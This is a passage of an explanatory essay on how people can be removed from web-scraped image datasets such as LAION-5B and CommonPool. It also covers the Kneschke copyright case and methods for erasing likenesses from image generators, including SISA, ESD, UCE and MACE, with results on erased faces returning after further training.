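The numbers are compatible because Human Rights Watch counted children and LAION counted links. Human Rights Watch's two reports describe 170 photographs from Brazil and 190 from Australia, or 360 in all. That is an average of two children per photograph, as one would expect from pictures of siblings, birthday parties and school classes. There were also more links (399) than photographs (360). Some photographs may have been at several addresses, or Human Rights Watch may have sent links that it left out of its published totals, but neither organisation explains the difference. The number 358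 appears in both counts, for Brazilian children and for links in LAION's larger batch, but this seems to be a coincidence.

LAION and Human Rights Watch disagree about how many of the links were a problem. LAION inspected them and says that only some contained private information about children. It seems to have been looking for sensitive details, while Human Rights Watch counted any child whose face was there without consent. A parent would probably side with Human Rights Watch, but the disagreement had no practical effect in this case because LAION removed every match as a precaution.

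Human Rights Watch found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after reviewing fewer than 5,850 rows, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Scaling that up to the whole dataset would give about 170 million photographs, which is absurd, so Human Rights Watch must have looked in places where it expected to find them. The dataset very likely contained many more than 170, but we can't estimate how many from this review.

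Some of the photographs had never been easy to find. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had marked "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results. Others were no longer on the public versions of their source websites. Human Rights Watch could examine LAION-5B only because the dataset is open, and outsiders can't do the same with a company's private training collection.

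### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

Microsoft had withdrawn a dataset before LAION did. In June 2019 it removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs for training face-recognition software, from its website, saying that "the research challenge is over". *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes how a group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version as training data for a 2019 competition, and uses that version in its own experiments. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found the original still on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, where people continued to download it.

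Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened to three datasets after their withdrawal, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which was made from camera footage of people on the Duke University campus. According to the summary in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), they found both datasets widely available through file-sharing sites and in derived versions. Researchers used them hundreds of times in published papers months after the withdrawal. Many may not have known they were using withdrawn data, since a derived dataset can have a different name.

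Use may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that an earlier study found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and that its own search in December 2022 found only four. I don't put much weight on the drop, because the later search was a Google search for the dataset's name and "GitHub". It would miss projects that use a renamed version, and no search of public code can count private use.

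These face datasets contained the photographs themselves, so each copy stayed complete. A copy of LAION's list becomes less useful every year as its links stop working, but the pictures a developer has already downloaded with the list remain, as they would in a copy of MS-Celeb-1M.

The private person's rows may also be in datasets that LAION did not make. In April 2023, another team released DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links and captions. It drew on Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, and its curators say that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. If LAION deletes her twelve rows, most may well remain in CommonPool. Hong and colleagues report that by the time of their audit people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including smaller subsets, 2.2 million times, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. One user can account for many downloads, so this is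 not a count of copies, but nobody could plausibly recall every copy.

CommonPool's curators tried to protect faces without removing anyone from the dataset. They ran a face detector over the pictures and published the position of each face it found, and the download tool blurs those areas by default. Models trained on the blurred pictures did about as well on the curators' tests as models trained on the unblurred ones. But users can switch the blurring off and use the published positions to find the faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector also missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Their audit of the dataset found credit card numbers, passport numbers and an estimated 136,000 or more images of résumés.

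Hong and colleagues argue that regulators should deal with the dataset, which they call the root, before the models trained on it. This order makes sense because once a curator deletes a photograph, later users don't have to. But LAION-5B and CommonPool were both built from Common Crawl, whose old archives don't change, so a curator who starts from those archives can collect the same captions and image addresses again. Roytburg reports that Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, has said it was LAION's job to filter what it took. No published audit appears to have checked how Common Crawl handles removal requests.

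### Finding one face among billions

A person who wants a row removed must first find it, separately in each dataset. LAION originally provided a website where anyone could type a name or a description and see matching pictures from LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues report that the site is no longer accessible, although a technically skilled user can still run the code at home. They add that the tool also helped anyone who wanted to gather information about somebody else.

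A search by name would find the actor in thousands of captions, though not in misspelt ones. It would find the private person only if her relative typed her name, and not from a caption such as "Mum at the lake". Most captions don't name the people in the picture, if the pictures of Abraham Lincoln are typical. When the caption of a group photograph names only her cousin, a search for the cousin finds the picture but a search for her doesn't, so she never learns that she is in it.

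The alternative is to search by face. Somebody would have to download the pictures again, since LAION discarded its own copies, compute an embedding for each face, and compare it with a photograph that the private person would have to supply. The searcher would also end up with face embeddings for everyone else in the dataset, which is close to the kind of database for which regulators fined Clearview AI. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used for identification.

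Using face-matching software to find a private person who appears in twelve of the dataset's photographs would not work very well. CommonPool's curators measured that their detector finds about 90% of faces, so if it missed 100 million images, the dataset contains around a billion images with faces. If the matching software mistook a stranger for her only once in a million comparisons, the search would return about 1,000 strangers along with her twelve photographs, and someone would have to look through them all. A stricter setting would return fewer strangers, but it would probably also miss a photograph of her laughing with her head turned.

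Even after someone finds the row, the publisher has to accept the removal request. LAION offers a takedown form for European data protection claims and removes entries if it can verify the claims. A name in a caption doesn't qualify if the picture shows somebody else. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a person found their own medical records through LAION-5B, and a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible.

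### Registries and signals

An opt-out registry is meant to spare people from writing to each developer. Hugging Face, which hosts the CommonPool list, integrated its dataset pages with a Spawning AI tool that lets people search a dataset and remove their personal information. A registry can work only if developers consult it before training. There is little public evidence about which developers did, and it is unclear whether Spawning's service still works as Hong and colleagues described it in 2025.

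Even if every developer honoured a registry, people would still have to know about a picture before they could register it. Registration would also not affect copies of the data that had already been downloaded. The actor might have to register fifty-two addresses for the same portrait if a newspaper, a studio and fifty fan sites each host it.

Website owners can refuse crawling for everyone pictured on their pages by putting instructions in robots.txt. Many began doing this in 2023, after the last of the web archives behind CommonPool was made. A developer who downloads CommonPool today uses image addresses collected before those refusals, and the download tool doesn't check the site's current robots.txt, for practical reasons given by one of the tool's developers. The tool does respect refusals attached to individual images, but a site owner who has blocked crawlers from the whole site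 may see no reason to mark thousands of pictures one by one.

### Kneschke against LAION

The leading court case about LAION-5B began in April 2023, when the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets and asked LAION to remove them. Kneschke sued after LAION replied that it held only links to publicly available files, as PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports.

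Kneschke based his claim on the copy LAION held while checking whether the caption fitted the picture. LAION downloaded pictures for this check, and in the second half of 2021 it downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by bots. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

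CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, sets out the appeal court's reasoning. Downloading the preview reproduced the photograph, and LAION had no permission. But German copyright law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information, and the court held that checking a picture against its caption was analysis of this kind. Rights holders can opt out, but only in machine-readable form, and Kneschke had not shown that the agency's plain-language ban was machine-readable in 2021. The court also accepted a separate exception for scientific research, even though companies can use LAION's list too.

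The point about machine-readable form may matter most to other people, because it depends on when the photograph was downloaded. Today's language models can reliably interpret a sentence in a website's terms, which software in 2021 could not do. A court considering a 2026 download might decide that the same sentence was machine-readable.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the open question was whether the law justified it, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this comparison a textbook example of data mining. Koch stressed that the case concerned only the making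 of the dataset, not any later training.

The German exceptions come from a European directive, so the judges may have to refer questions to the European Union's Court of Justice before ruling. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described them as poised to do so. Their decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), and a referral would delay the final judgment, possibly for a long time.

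Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so Kneschke's case against LAION offers the people pictured very little directly. The actor could not have brought a similar claim over a press portrait, and the claim over the lake photograph would belong to the relative who took it. LAION's own rules are more favorable to the people pictured. It lets a person whose face is in a picture ask for the row to be deleted, but tells copyright owners that the research exception covers its use of their work. If Kneschke wins, the injunction he wants would stop LAION from copying his photograph again, but developers who already have the picture would keep it.

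## Methods for erasing a person from trained weights

A developer that has deleted its photographs of the actor and the private person must still decide what to do about the model it trained on them. One option is exact unlearning, which retrains the model, wholly or in part, so that the result is what training without the photographs would have given. The other is approximate unlearning, which changes the trained model to reduce the photographs' influence but doesn't guarantee that result.

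The guarantee needs a careful definition, because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare the whole range of models that each procedure could produce:

P(model | train on D and d, then unlearn d) = P(model | train on D)

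where d is the photograph to forget and D is the rest of the data. Inspecting the weights can't settle whether a developer has met this standard, since two models with different weights may come from the same data. The person who asked has to rely on the developer's procedure. Differential privacy, a way of training that caps the influence of any single example, falls short of the definition because a cap of zero would stop the model from learning anything.

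### The price of starting again

The simplest exact method is to retrain the whole model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics chip. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts retraining Stable Diffusion at over 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. If a run costs $600,000, as Verma and colleagues estimated, each hour costs about $4. A thousand chips working together would finish in just over six days.

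Retraining for the private person alone would cost $50,000 per photograph. But a developer can collect requests and retrain once, which for 10,000 people would cost $60 each. Companies also train new models periodically, and leaving pictures out of a planned run adds little expense beyond the work of finding them. The expense is a good reason not to retrain after every request, but a weak reason for a large company never to do it. A university group may not have the money to retrain. Outsiders can't calculate these costs for the leading commercial models because the developers don't publish the figures, but the training runs are presumably much larger.

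Retraining also removes only what the developer finds. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues then gave 4,703 risky prompts to version 1.4 and to the retrained model, and a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

### Training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make exact unlearning cheaper with a scheme called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With the numbers from their main tests, and the lake photograph somewhere in the data, it works like this:

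1. The developer splits the training data at random into 20 shards of equal size. The lake photograph lands in one of them, say shard 7.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the 20 models exchange nothing, so only model 7 ever learns from the photograph.
3. Within each shard the developer makes 50 slices. Model 7 trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, then on slices 1 to 3, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
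4. When a user puts a question to the system, all 20 models answer and the majority wins.

If the photograph was in slice 40, the developer deletes it, loads the copy of model 7 saved after slice 39, and continues training from there. The other 19 models stay as they are. With S shards and R slices, this speeds up retraining for one deletion by at most a factor of (R + 1)S/2, which is 510 here.

The measured speedups were far smaller, because deletions rarely come one at a time. Processing eight deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. Processing 39 deletions in a harder task, sorting ImageNet photographs into categories, was only 1.36 times faster. This is about what one would expect, since 39 deletions scattered at random over 20 shards affect about 17 of them. ImageNet accuracy, measured as the share of photographs whose correct label was among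 the system's top five guesses, also fell by 19.45 percentage points. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about two points by starting each model from one already trained on other data. With an image generator, this would only move the problem to the starting model, which would also have to be trained on web photographs.

SISA also suits large image generators poorly for other reasons. Its models can vote on how to classify a photograph, but voting doesn't work for generating one. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) dealt with a similar difficulty by pooling artificial database records generated by each model. With images, a user who wants one portrait would get it from a single model trained on a twentieth of the data. The developer could instead average the 20 models' noise estimates in every denoising cycle, but each picture would then take 20 times the computation.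 Either way, the system would consist of what *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls weak learners.

The private person's twelve photographs would land in about nine of the 20 shards, and the actor's 12,000 in all of them, so sharding would not reduce the retraining his request requires. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests across several shards among SISA's limitations. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to want deleted, but to put each person's pictures in one shard, a developer would first have to know who is in every picture. The developer also has to adopt SISA before training begins, so it can't help with any generator trained in the ordinary way.

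### Forgetting a photograph or forgetting a face

Some approximate methods, called data unlearning, try to make a model behave as though it had never seen particular images. Others, called concept erasure, try to remove a subject, such as a named person, whichever images the model learned it from. Gandikota and colleagues stress that the usual unlearning methods need a known set of training examples, while a model may have learned a concept from a large and unknown part of its data.

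If the model has memorised the lake photograph, erasing the private person's name may not help, because a caption such as "Mum at the lake" could still reproduce it. Erasing the actor's name may stop the model from drawing him on request while his 12,000 photographs still influence how it draws dinner jackets and film premieres. A developer that has only erased his name should not tell him that his photographs no longer affect the model.

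*PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone et al., 2026) treats identity unlearning as a separate problem again. It deals with generators that take a face embedding instead of a name, so there is no word to erase.

### Steering away from a name

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. The developer makes a second copy of the model and trains it to move away from a name whenever a user types it. The original copy stays frozen and supplies the training signal. In the notation used for ordinary training, the target is

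ε̂ⁿᵉʷ(z, t, c) ← ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t) − η [ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t, c) − ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t)]

Here z is the noisy grid, t is the noise level and c is the embedding of the name to erase. ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t, c) is the frozen model's estimate of the noise when it receives the name, and ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t) is its estimate when it receives no prompt. ε̂ⁿᵉʷ(z, t, c) is the estimate the copy being trained should learn to produce for the name. η sets the strength of the push and is normally 1.

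The term in square brackets is the difference between the frozen model's estimates with and without the actor's name. Suppose that, for one number in the grid, the frozen model estimates 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 with the name. The target subtracts the difference of 0.20 from 0.50 to give 0.30, so the new model moves as far away from the actor as the frozen model moved towards him.

The equation comes from a statement about probabilities:

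Pⁿᵉʷ(x) ∝ Pᵒˡᵈ(x) / Pᵒˡᵈ(c | x)^η

where x is a picture, ∝ means "in proportion to", and Pᵒˡᵈ(c | x) is the probability, according to the old model, that the picture shows c. The more a picture looks like the actor, the less often the new model should produce it. Bayes' rule replaces this probability with the model's chances of producing the picture with and without the name, and the two noise estimates stand in for those.

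In each training step, the program partly generates a picture from the actor's name, runs the frozen model on it twice, computes the target and adjusts the new copy toward it. It does this 1,000 times with one picture at a time, which is a tiny fraction of the original training. The method needs no photographs of the actor, so he doesn't have to supply any and the developer doesn't have to find the 12,000 in its data.

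The developer must also choose which weights to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u changes only the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x left images in other painters' styles nearly unchanged, while ESD-u removed some of Van Gogh's traits from those images too. They recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can draw without any word for it in the prompt. The actor's case looks more like a named style, but a user who describes his best-known role without naming him might still get his face.

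ESD would not help the private person. The model never learned to connect her name with her face, so the bracket contains only the general associations of her name, perhaps an age, a sex and an ethnicity. Subtracting these would change the strangers the model draws for her name, and probably those it draws for other women with her surname.

### Rewriting a name in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, avoid training altogether. Each cross-attention layer holds two tables of weights. One turns a word's embedding into a key, which helps decide which regions of the picture the word affects, and the other turns it into a value, which decides what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, replaces each table W with a new one that sends the erased name somewhere else and leaves chosen names where they were.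 The new table minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − Wᵒˡᵈ gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − Wᵒˡᵈ pⱼ‖²

Wᵒˡᵈ is the original table, each cᵢ is the embedding of a name to erase, gᵢ is the embedding of its replacement (such as "a man"), and each pⱼ is the embedding of something to preserve. The first sum is small when an erased name gives the result that its replacement used to give. The second is small when the preserved embeddings give the same results as before.

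Because W enters only through squares, ordinary calculus finds the minimum. Setting the slope to zero gives W(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ) = Σᵢ Wᵒˡᵈgᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ Wᵒˡᵈpⱼpⱼᵀ, and so

W = (Σᵢ Wᵒˡᵈ gᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ Wᵒˡᵈ pⱼ pⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so a product such as pⱼpⱼᵀ is a matrix (a table of numbers), and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix. The calculation takes less than a minute.

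A toy case with two-number embeddings shows how this affects people on neither list. Here Wᵒˡᵈ is the identity, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The developer redirects the actor's name, (1, 0), to (0, 1), which is also the only name it preserves. The first bracket then has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second is the identity, which is its own inverse, so W has the same rows as the first bracket. W therefore turns any embedding (x, y) into (0, x + y).

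The actor's name moves to (0, 1) as intended, and the preserved name stays at (0, 1). A third person's name, which was not included in the edit, moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This person and the preserved one were distinguishable to the model before the edit, but now their names point in the same direction, and the third person's is 40% longer. A user who types the third person's name would get something like the preserved person, perhaps exaggerated.

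Adding the third person to the preserved list helps only partly. Repeating the calculation puts the third person at (0.3, 1.1), which is closer to the original (0.6, 0.8) but still not very close. The actor's name now lands at (0.18, 0.82), so he is not fully erased, and the person at (0, 1) moves to (0.24, 0.76). No table can erase the actor and leave both other people unchanged, because the third embedding is 0.6 of the actor's plus 0.8 of the preserved person's, and multiplying by a table always keeps such sums intact.

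Names still overlap in early Stable Diffusion models, even though their embeddings of 768 numbers leave far more room to keep people apart than the two numbers in the toy case. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, compared names inside Stable Diffusion's text encoder and found a similarity of 0.506 between Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman and 0.460 between Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, compared with 0.6 between the actor and the third person in the toy case. The people most at risk are namesakes and people whose names appear in similar captions. If the toy case's two numbers describe features of a face rather than a name, the same arithmetic explains harm to lookalikes.

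Overlap can also help the person who asked. Erasing one spelling of Thandiwe Newton's name, for example, should largely erase the other.

In practice, the formula needs a third term to guarantee that the second bracket has an inverse. Without a preserved name in the toy case, the bracket has no inverse and there is no unique answer. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates the method with this term, which also helps preserve other concepts.

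Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE on artists' styles and on objects. From a set of 1,000 artists, they erased some and preserved the rest. Erasing up to 100 did little damage to ordinary pictures, but the model broke down at 500, which would be a small number of removal requests for a model trained on billions of pictures. Its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 31.32 to 21.06. Its FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, rose from 14.49 to 72.40.

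### A hundred names at once

MACE, the method of Lu and colleagues, combines a calculation like UCE's with training. It is based on the observation that erasing the words of a name is not enough, because the text encoder mixes information among the words of a prompt. In "Bill Clinton smiling", for example, the embedding of "smiling" carries some information about Clinton. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

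MACE first edits how the model treats the words that appear alongside a person's name. A closed-form calculation makes "smiling" in a prompt about Bill Clinton behave as it would in the same prompt about a generic person. MACE then trains a separate LoRA for each name. The original model generates eight pictures of the person, software marks where the person appears in them, and 50 training steps weaken the attention between the name and that region. Most of these steps use low noise levels, because at high noise levels a portrait is still a vague face that could become anyone named Bill, and training there would also damage the model's pictures of people like Bill Murray. A final calculation finds a single set of weights that treats each erased name as its own LoRA would.

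Lu and colleagues tested MACE on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws very recognisably. They erased 100 and tried to keep the other 100, then used Giphy's celebrity detector to identify the generated portraits. They also tested versions of MACE with parts removed.

| Version | Erased people still recognised | Kept people still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
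| Editing the other words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| One LoRA per name, merged by weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| One LoRA per name, merged by calculation | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full MACE, with training at low noise levels | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The weighted sum erased people almost perfectly, but it also erased two thirds of the people the model was supposed to keep. Full MACE erased about a tenth of them. If the actor were among the 100 people targeted for erasure and matched the average, the detector would still recognise about one portrait in 23, and a human fan might recognise more.

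Among the older methods, UCE worked for up to about ten erased celebrities, but beyond that its images of the people meant to be kept quickly got worse. ESD erased well, but many of its images for erased names no longer contained a human face. MACE also did worse with 100 names than with ten, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could limit it when there are thousands of names to erase.

### Sparing similar faces

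Most later work on erasing identities tries to reduce this collateral damage. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that removing one face easily affects others because a model uses much of the same machinery to draw all faces. Its method, CARE, tries to separate what is particular to the target from what faces share. When CARE erased Bruce Lee, the FID of pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.89, against 13.11 with an earlier method called AdaVD (lower is better). The scores for Melania Trump were closer, at 4.37 with CARE and 5.08 with AdaVD. CARE also removed more of Lee himself.

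*Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) says that erasure damages other concepts partly because the target is a bare name. When a model draws Barack Obama, it also tends to draw a business suit and an American flag. A method such as ESD pushes against the whole picture, so it may weaken suits and flags as well. The paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share a scene, so "Henry Cavill waving" should come to produce an unnamed person waving. Adding more prompts only on the erasing side makes the damage worse. In a test that erased garbage trucks, the model's success in drawing other objects was 0.652 after plain ESD, 0.566 with extra prompts and 0.775 with pairs. For celebrities, the pairs roughly halved the score for how much of the person remained.

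Actors often appear with other people, and erasing one may also distort the others in the picture. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this with prompts for two celebrities in one picture, one to remove and one to keep. Most of the methods it compared either altered the whole picture or failed to suppress the target. Its own method better balanced removing one person with keeping the other, although another method, GLoCE, sometimes kept the second person slightly better.

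Shivam and colleagues chose eight celebrities to erase and paired each with four "neighbours", people whose likenesses the erasure was likely to damage, such as Joe Biden and Abraham Lincoln for Barack Obama. Faces generated for the erased names had an average similarity of 0.160 to those from the unedited model, compared with 0.760 for the neighbours. The average for erased names excludes the 20.8% of pictures in which the software found no face. On a combined score based on faces, where higher is better, their method reached 0.636, compared with 0.543 for UCE and 0.138 for ESD, two older methods. But ESD beat UCE on a score based on CLIP embeddings, so their ranking depends on the measure. Shivam and colleagues note that there is no standard test for damage to neighbours.

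One method leaves the image model's weights unchanged and corrects the prompt's representation each time someone generates a picture. It is closer to an output filter than to erasure, because anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch it off.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisualErase* that most methods only redirect a name and leave the model able to draw the face. They generated pictures of Taylor Swift and replaced her face in each with an invented one, keeping the pose, clothes and scene. They then trained the model on 50 such pairs to turn a noisy version of the original into the edited picture, both with and without the caption. Removing the ability to draw the face should matter most when someone deliberately tries to recover it, or when further ordinary training accidentally brings it back, which is called resurgence. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes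 that designers of erasure methods have paid little attention to whether their results survive such training.

### Newer generators

Most of these methods were built for early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 23 methods, including their own, and found only seven that cover Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux. Both generators use a transformer that passes words and image patches through shared layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention tables that UCE and MACE were written for. ESD and UCE now have code for Flux, but MACE does not.

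The best figures on Flux come from *GEM* (2026), which erased Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel in separate tests and checked whether the model could still draw Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The original model drew all five recognisably every time. After erasure with GEM, a detector still found the erased person in 2 of 100 pictures and recognised the other three in 90%. With ESD, it recognised those three in 82.67% of pictures. EraseFlow erased its target completely, but the detector recognised the others in only 30.67% of pictures. A developer who reported only that the person was erased could be hiding similar damage to other people's likenesses.

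Not all erasure methods work on every kind of generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that closed-form edits such as UCE, which need no retraining, also work on autoregressive models, while MACE does not because it relies on a diffusion model's noise schedule. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) covers generators that need only a few steps per picture instead of dozens. Its method generates pictures of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt, edits each into an anonymous woman or man, and trains on the pairs. *EraseSAE* (2026) extends erasure to video. After it removed one of five celebrities, a detector recognised the other four with an average accuracy of 58.60% in one video model and 61.50% in another. Most competing methods did no better on this measure, so erasure appears to be harder in video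 than in still pictures.

### Erasing a face that arrives as a photograph

Erasing a name does nothing about reference images. Two studies from 2026 try to make a generator fail on one particular face.

Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues work with Arc2Face, a generator that takes an ArcFace embedding as its input. Their target resembles ESD's, but it replaces the estimate without a prompt with the estimate for another face, called the anchor:

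ε̂ⁿᵉʷ(z, t, f) ← ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t, a) − η [ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t, f) − ε̂ᵒˡᵈ(z, t, a)]

where f is the embedding of the face to forget and a that of the anchor. An anchor too similar to f barely changes the model, and one too different spoils its pictures, so they pick faces with a similarity of about 0.2. A second training term, with ten times the weight, holds other people's faces in place. The method adjusts only 4.29% of the model's weights.

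The anchor is another real person from the dataset. After the edit, if someone uploads the targeted person's photograph and asks for a degrading picture, the model produces one that resembles the anchor, who never agreed to be used this way. A developer could presumably use an invented face instead.

*IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) retrains only the encoder that reads the uploaded photograph and leaves the image model unchanged. It swaps the target's face for somebody else's, finds which numbers in the embedding change most, and trains the encoder to shift only those. In a test with one erased person, the generated face had a similarity of 0.01 to the uploaded photograph, and of 0.15 when the tester used a different photograph of the same person. For everyone else, similarity stayed at 0.55. Shifting the whole embedding instead lowered other people's similarity to 0.14. The edited encoder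 also works in other generators that use the same encoder.

This could help the targeted person, because it needs only one photograph of her and doesn't depend on whether a model ever trained on her face. "Unlearning" is a loose term for it, though. If the encoder never learned her face in particular, the developer has to teach it to treat her differently, which requires obtaining and processing her photograph. The stranger can avoid the change by using an older copy of the encoder, and his LoRA doesn't need the encoder.

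### Celebrities and private people

None of these studies erased the name of a private person. ESD and UCE were first used to erase artists' styles and objects, and later studies tested erasure on famous people. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erases ten celebrities, including Adam Driver and Anne Hathaway, by redirecting their names to the word "celebrity".

| Study | People erased in tests |
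|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities |
| Shivam and colleagues | 8 celebrities, including Barack Obama and Lionel Messi |
| *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk, Bill Clinton |
| *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* | Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe |
| *GEM* | Albert Einstein, Angela Merkel |
| Xiang and colleagues | Taylor Swift |
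| Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues | Faces from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs |
| Shi and colleagues | Faces from CelebA-HQ |

Testing on celebrities is partly a practical choice, since Giphy's detector can identify only the celebrities it knows. It also makes sense for methods that erase names, because a model that has never connected a name with a face has nothing to erase. Results for systems that work from uploaded photographs are more likely to carry over to private people, because those systems don't need to know the person already, although their encoders may have seen more pictures of celebrities.

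The gap is widest for people between the two extremes. A regional politician with 400 captioned pictures has more than the number at which imitation seems to begin, but far fewer than the stars in these tests. Lu and colleagues deliberately picked people whom the model draws almost perfectly. Nobody appears to have tested whether a half-learned face is easier to erase, because the model has learned less of it, or harder to separate from the faces the model confuses it with.

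## Whether an erased likeness stays erased

A developer that tells the actor it has erased him from a model could mean three things. The weakest claim is that prompting the model with his name no longer produces his face. A stronger claim is that nobody can get his face from the model by other means, such as a different prompt or further training. The strongest is that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on his photographs, which is what exact unlearning guarantees.

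A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. When Lu and colleagues erased celebrities with ESD, many of the pictures generated for the erased names no longer contained a human face. This meets a standard that covers only what the name produces. But a model never trained on a celebrity's photographs would draw a plausible stranger for the name, as it does for other unfamiliar names, so the missing face is a sign that the developer removed something. A model retrained without any of the celebrity's photographs meets the strictest standard, yet a user can still get the celebrity's face by uploading a press photograph.

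### A hundred celebrities after further training

Models usually keep changing after a likeness is erased, because developers update them and outsiders fine-tune the published ones. *Unstable Unlearning*, an MIT study by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues first posted in October 2024, tested whether this ordinary training unintentionally brings erased people back.

They started with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erased 100 celebrities with each of seven methods, using the same celebrities and prompts as Lu and colleagues. They then trained each edited model for another 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten celebrities who were not on the erased list, including Amy Winehouse, George Takei and Jimmy Carter. They asked each model for portraits of the 100 erased people and counted how often Giphy's celebrity detector identified the right person. The figures are averages over three runs.

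| Method | Erased people recognised before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The detector recognised these people in about 96% of the unedited model's portraits, so the extra training almost completely undid ESD's erasure. SDD and SalUn had not erased people well in the first place. EraseDiff is more worrying because its developer would have found no recognisable portraits at release. If the actor's results matched the ESD average, the detector would recognise him in one in seven portraits after the erasure and in nineteen out of twenty after an unrelated update.

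After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 training steps on the same 250 pictures brought some of them back. ESD became more vulnerable as the number of erased names grew, but the other six methods did not. Results were similar for the three methods tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where recognition rose from 29.1% to 92.9% for ESD but only from 0.2% to 0.4% for UCE.

Some other subjects came back less readily than faces. After the researchers erased Iron Man and trained on other fictional characters, he reappeared in at most 36.7% of pictures, and never with UCE. Erased objects such as ships and birds returned almost completely with ESD and EraseDiff but not with MACE, whose rate fell from 4.5% to 3.3%. The researchers report modest resurgence with MACE in all four of their tasks, which doesn't fit this decrease.

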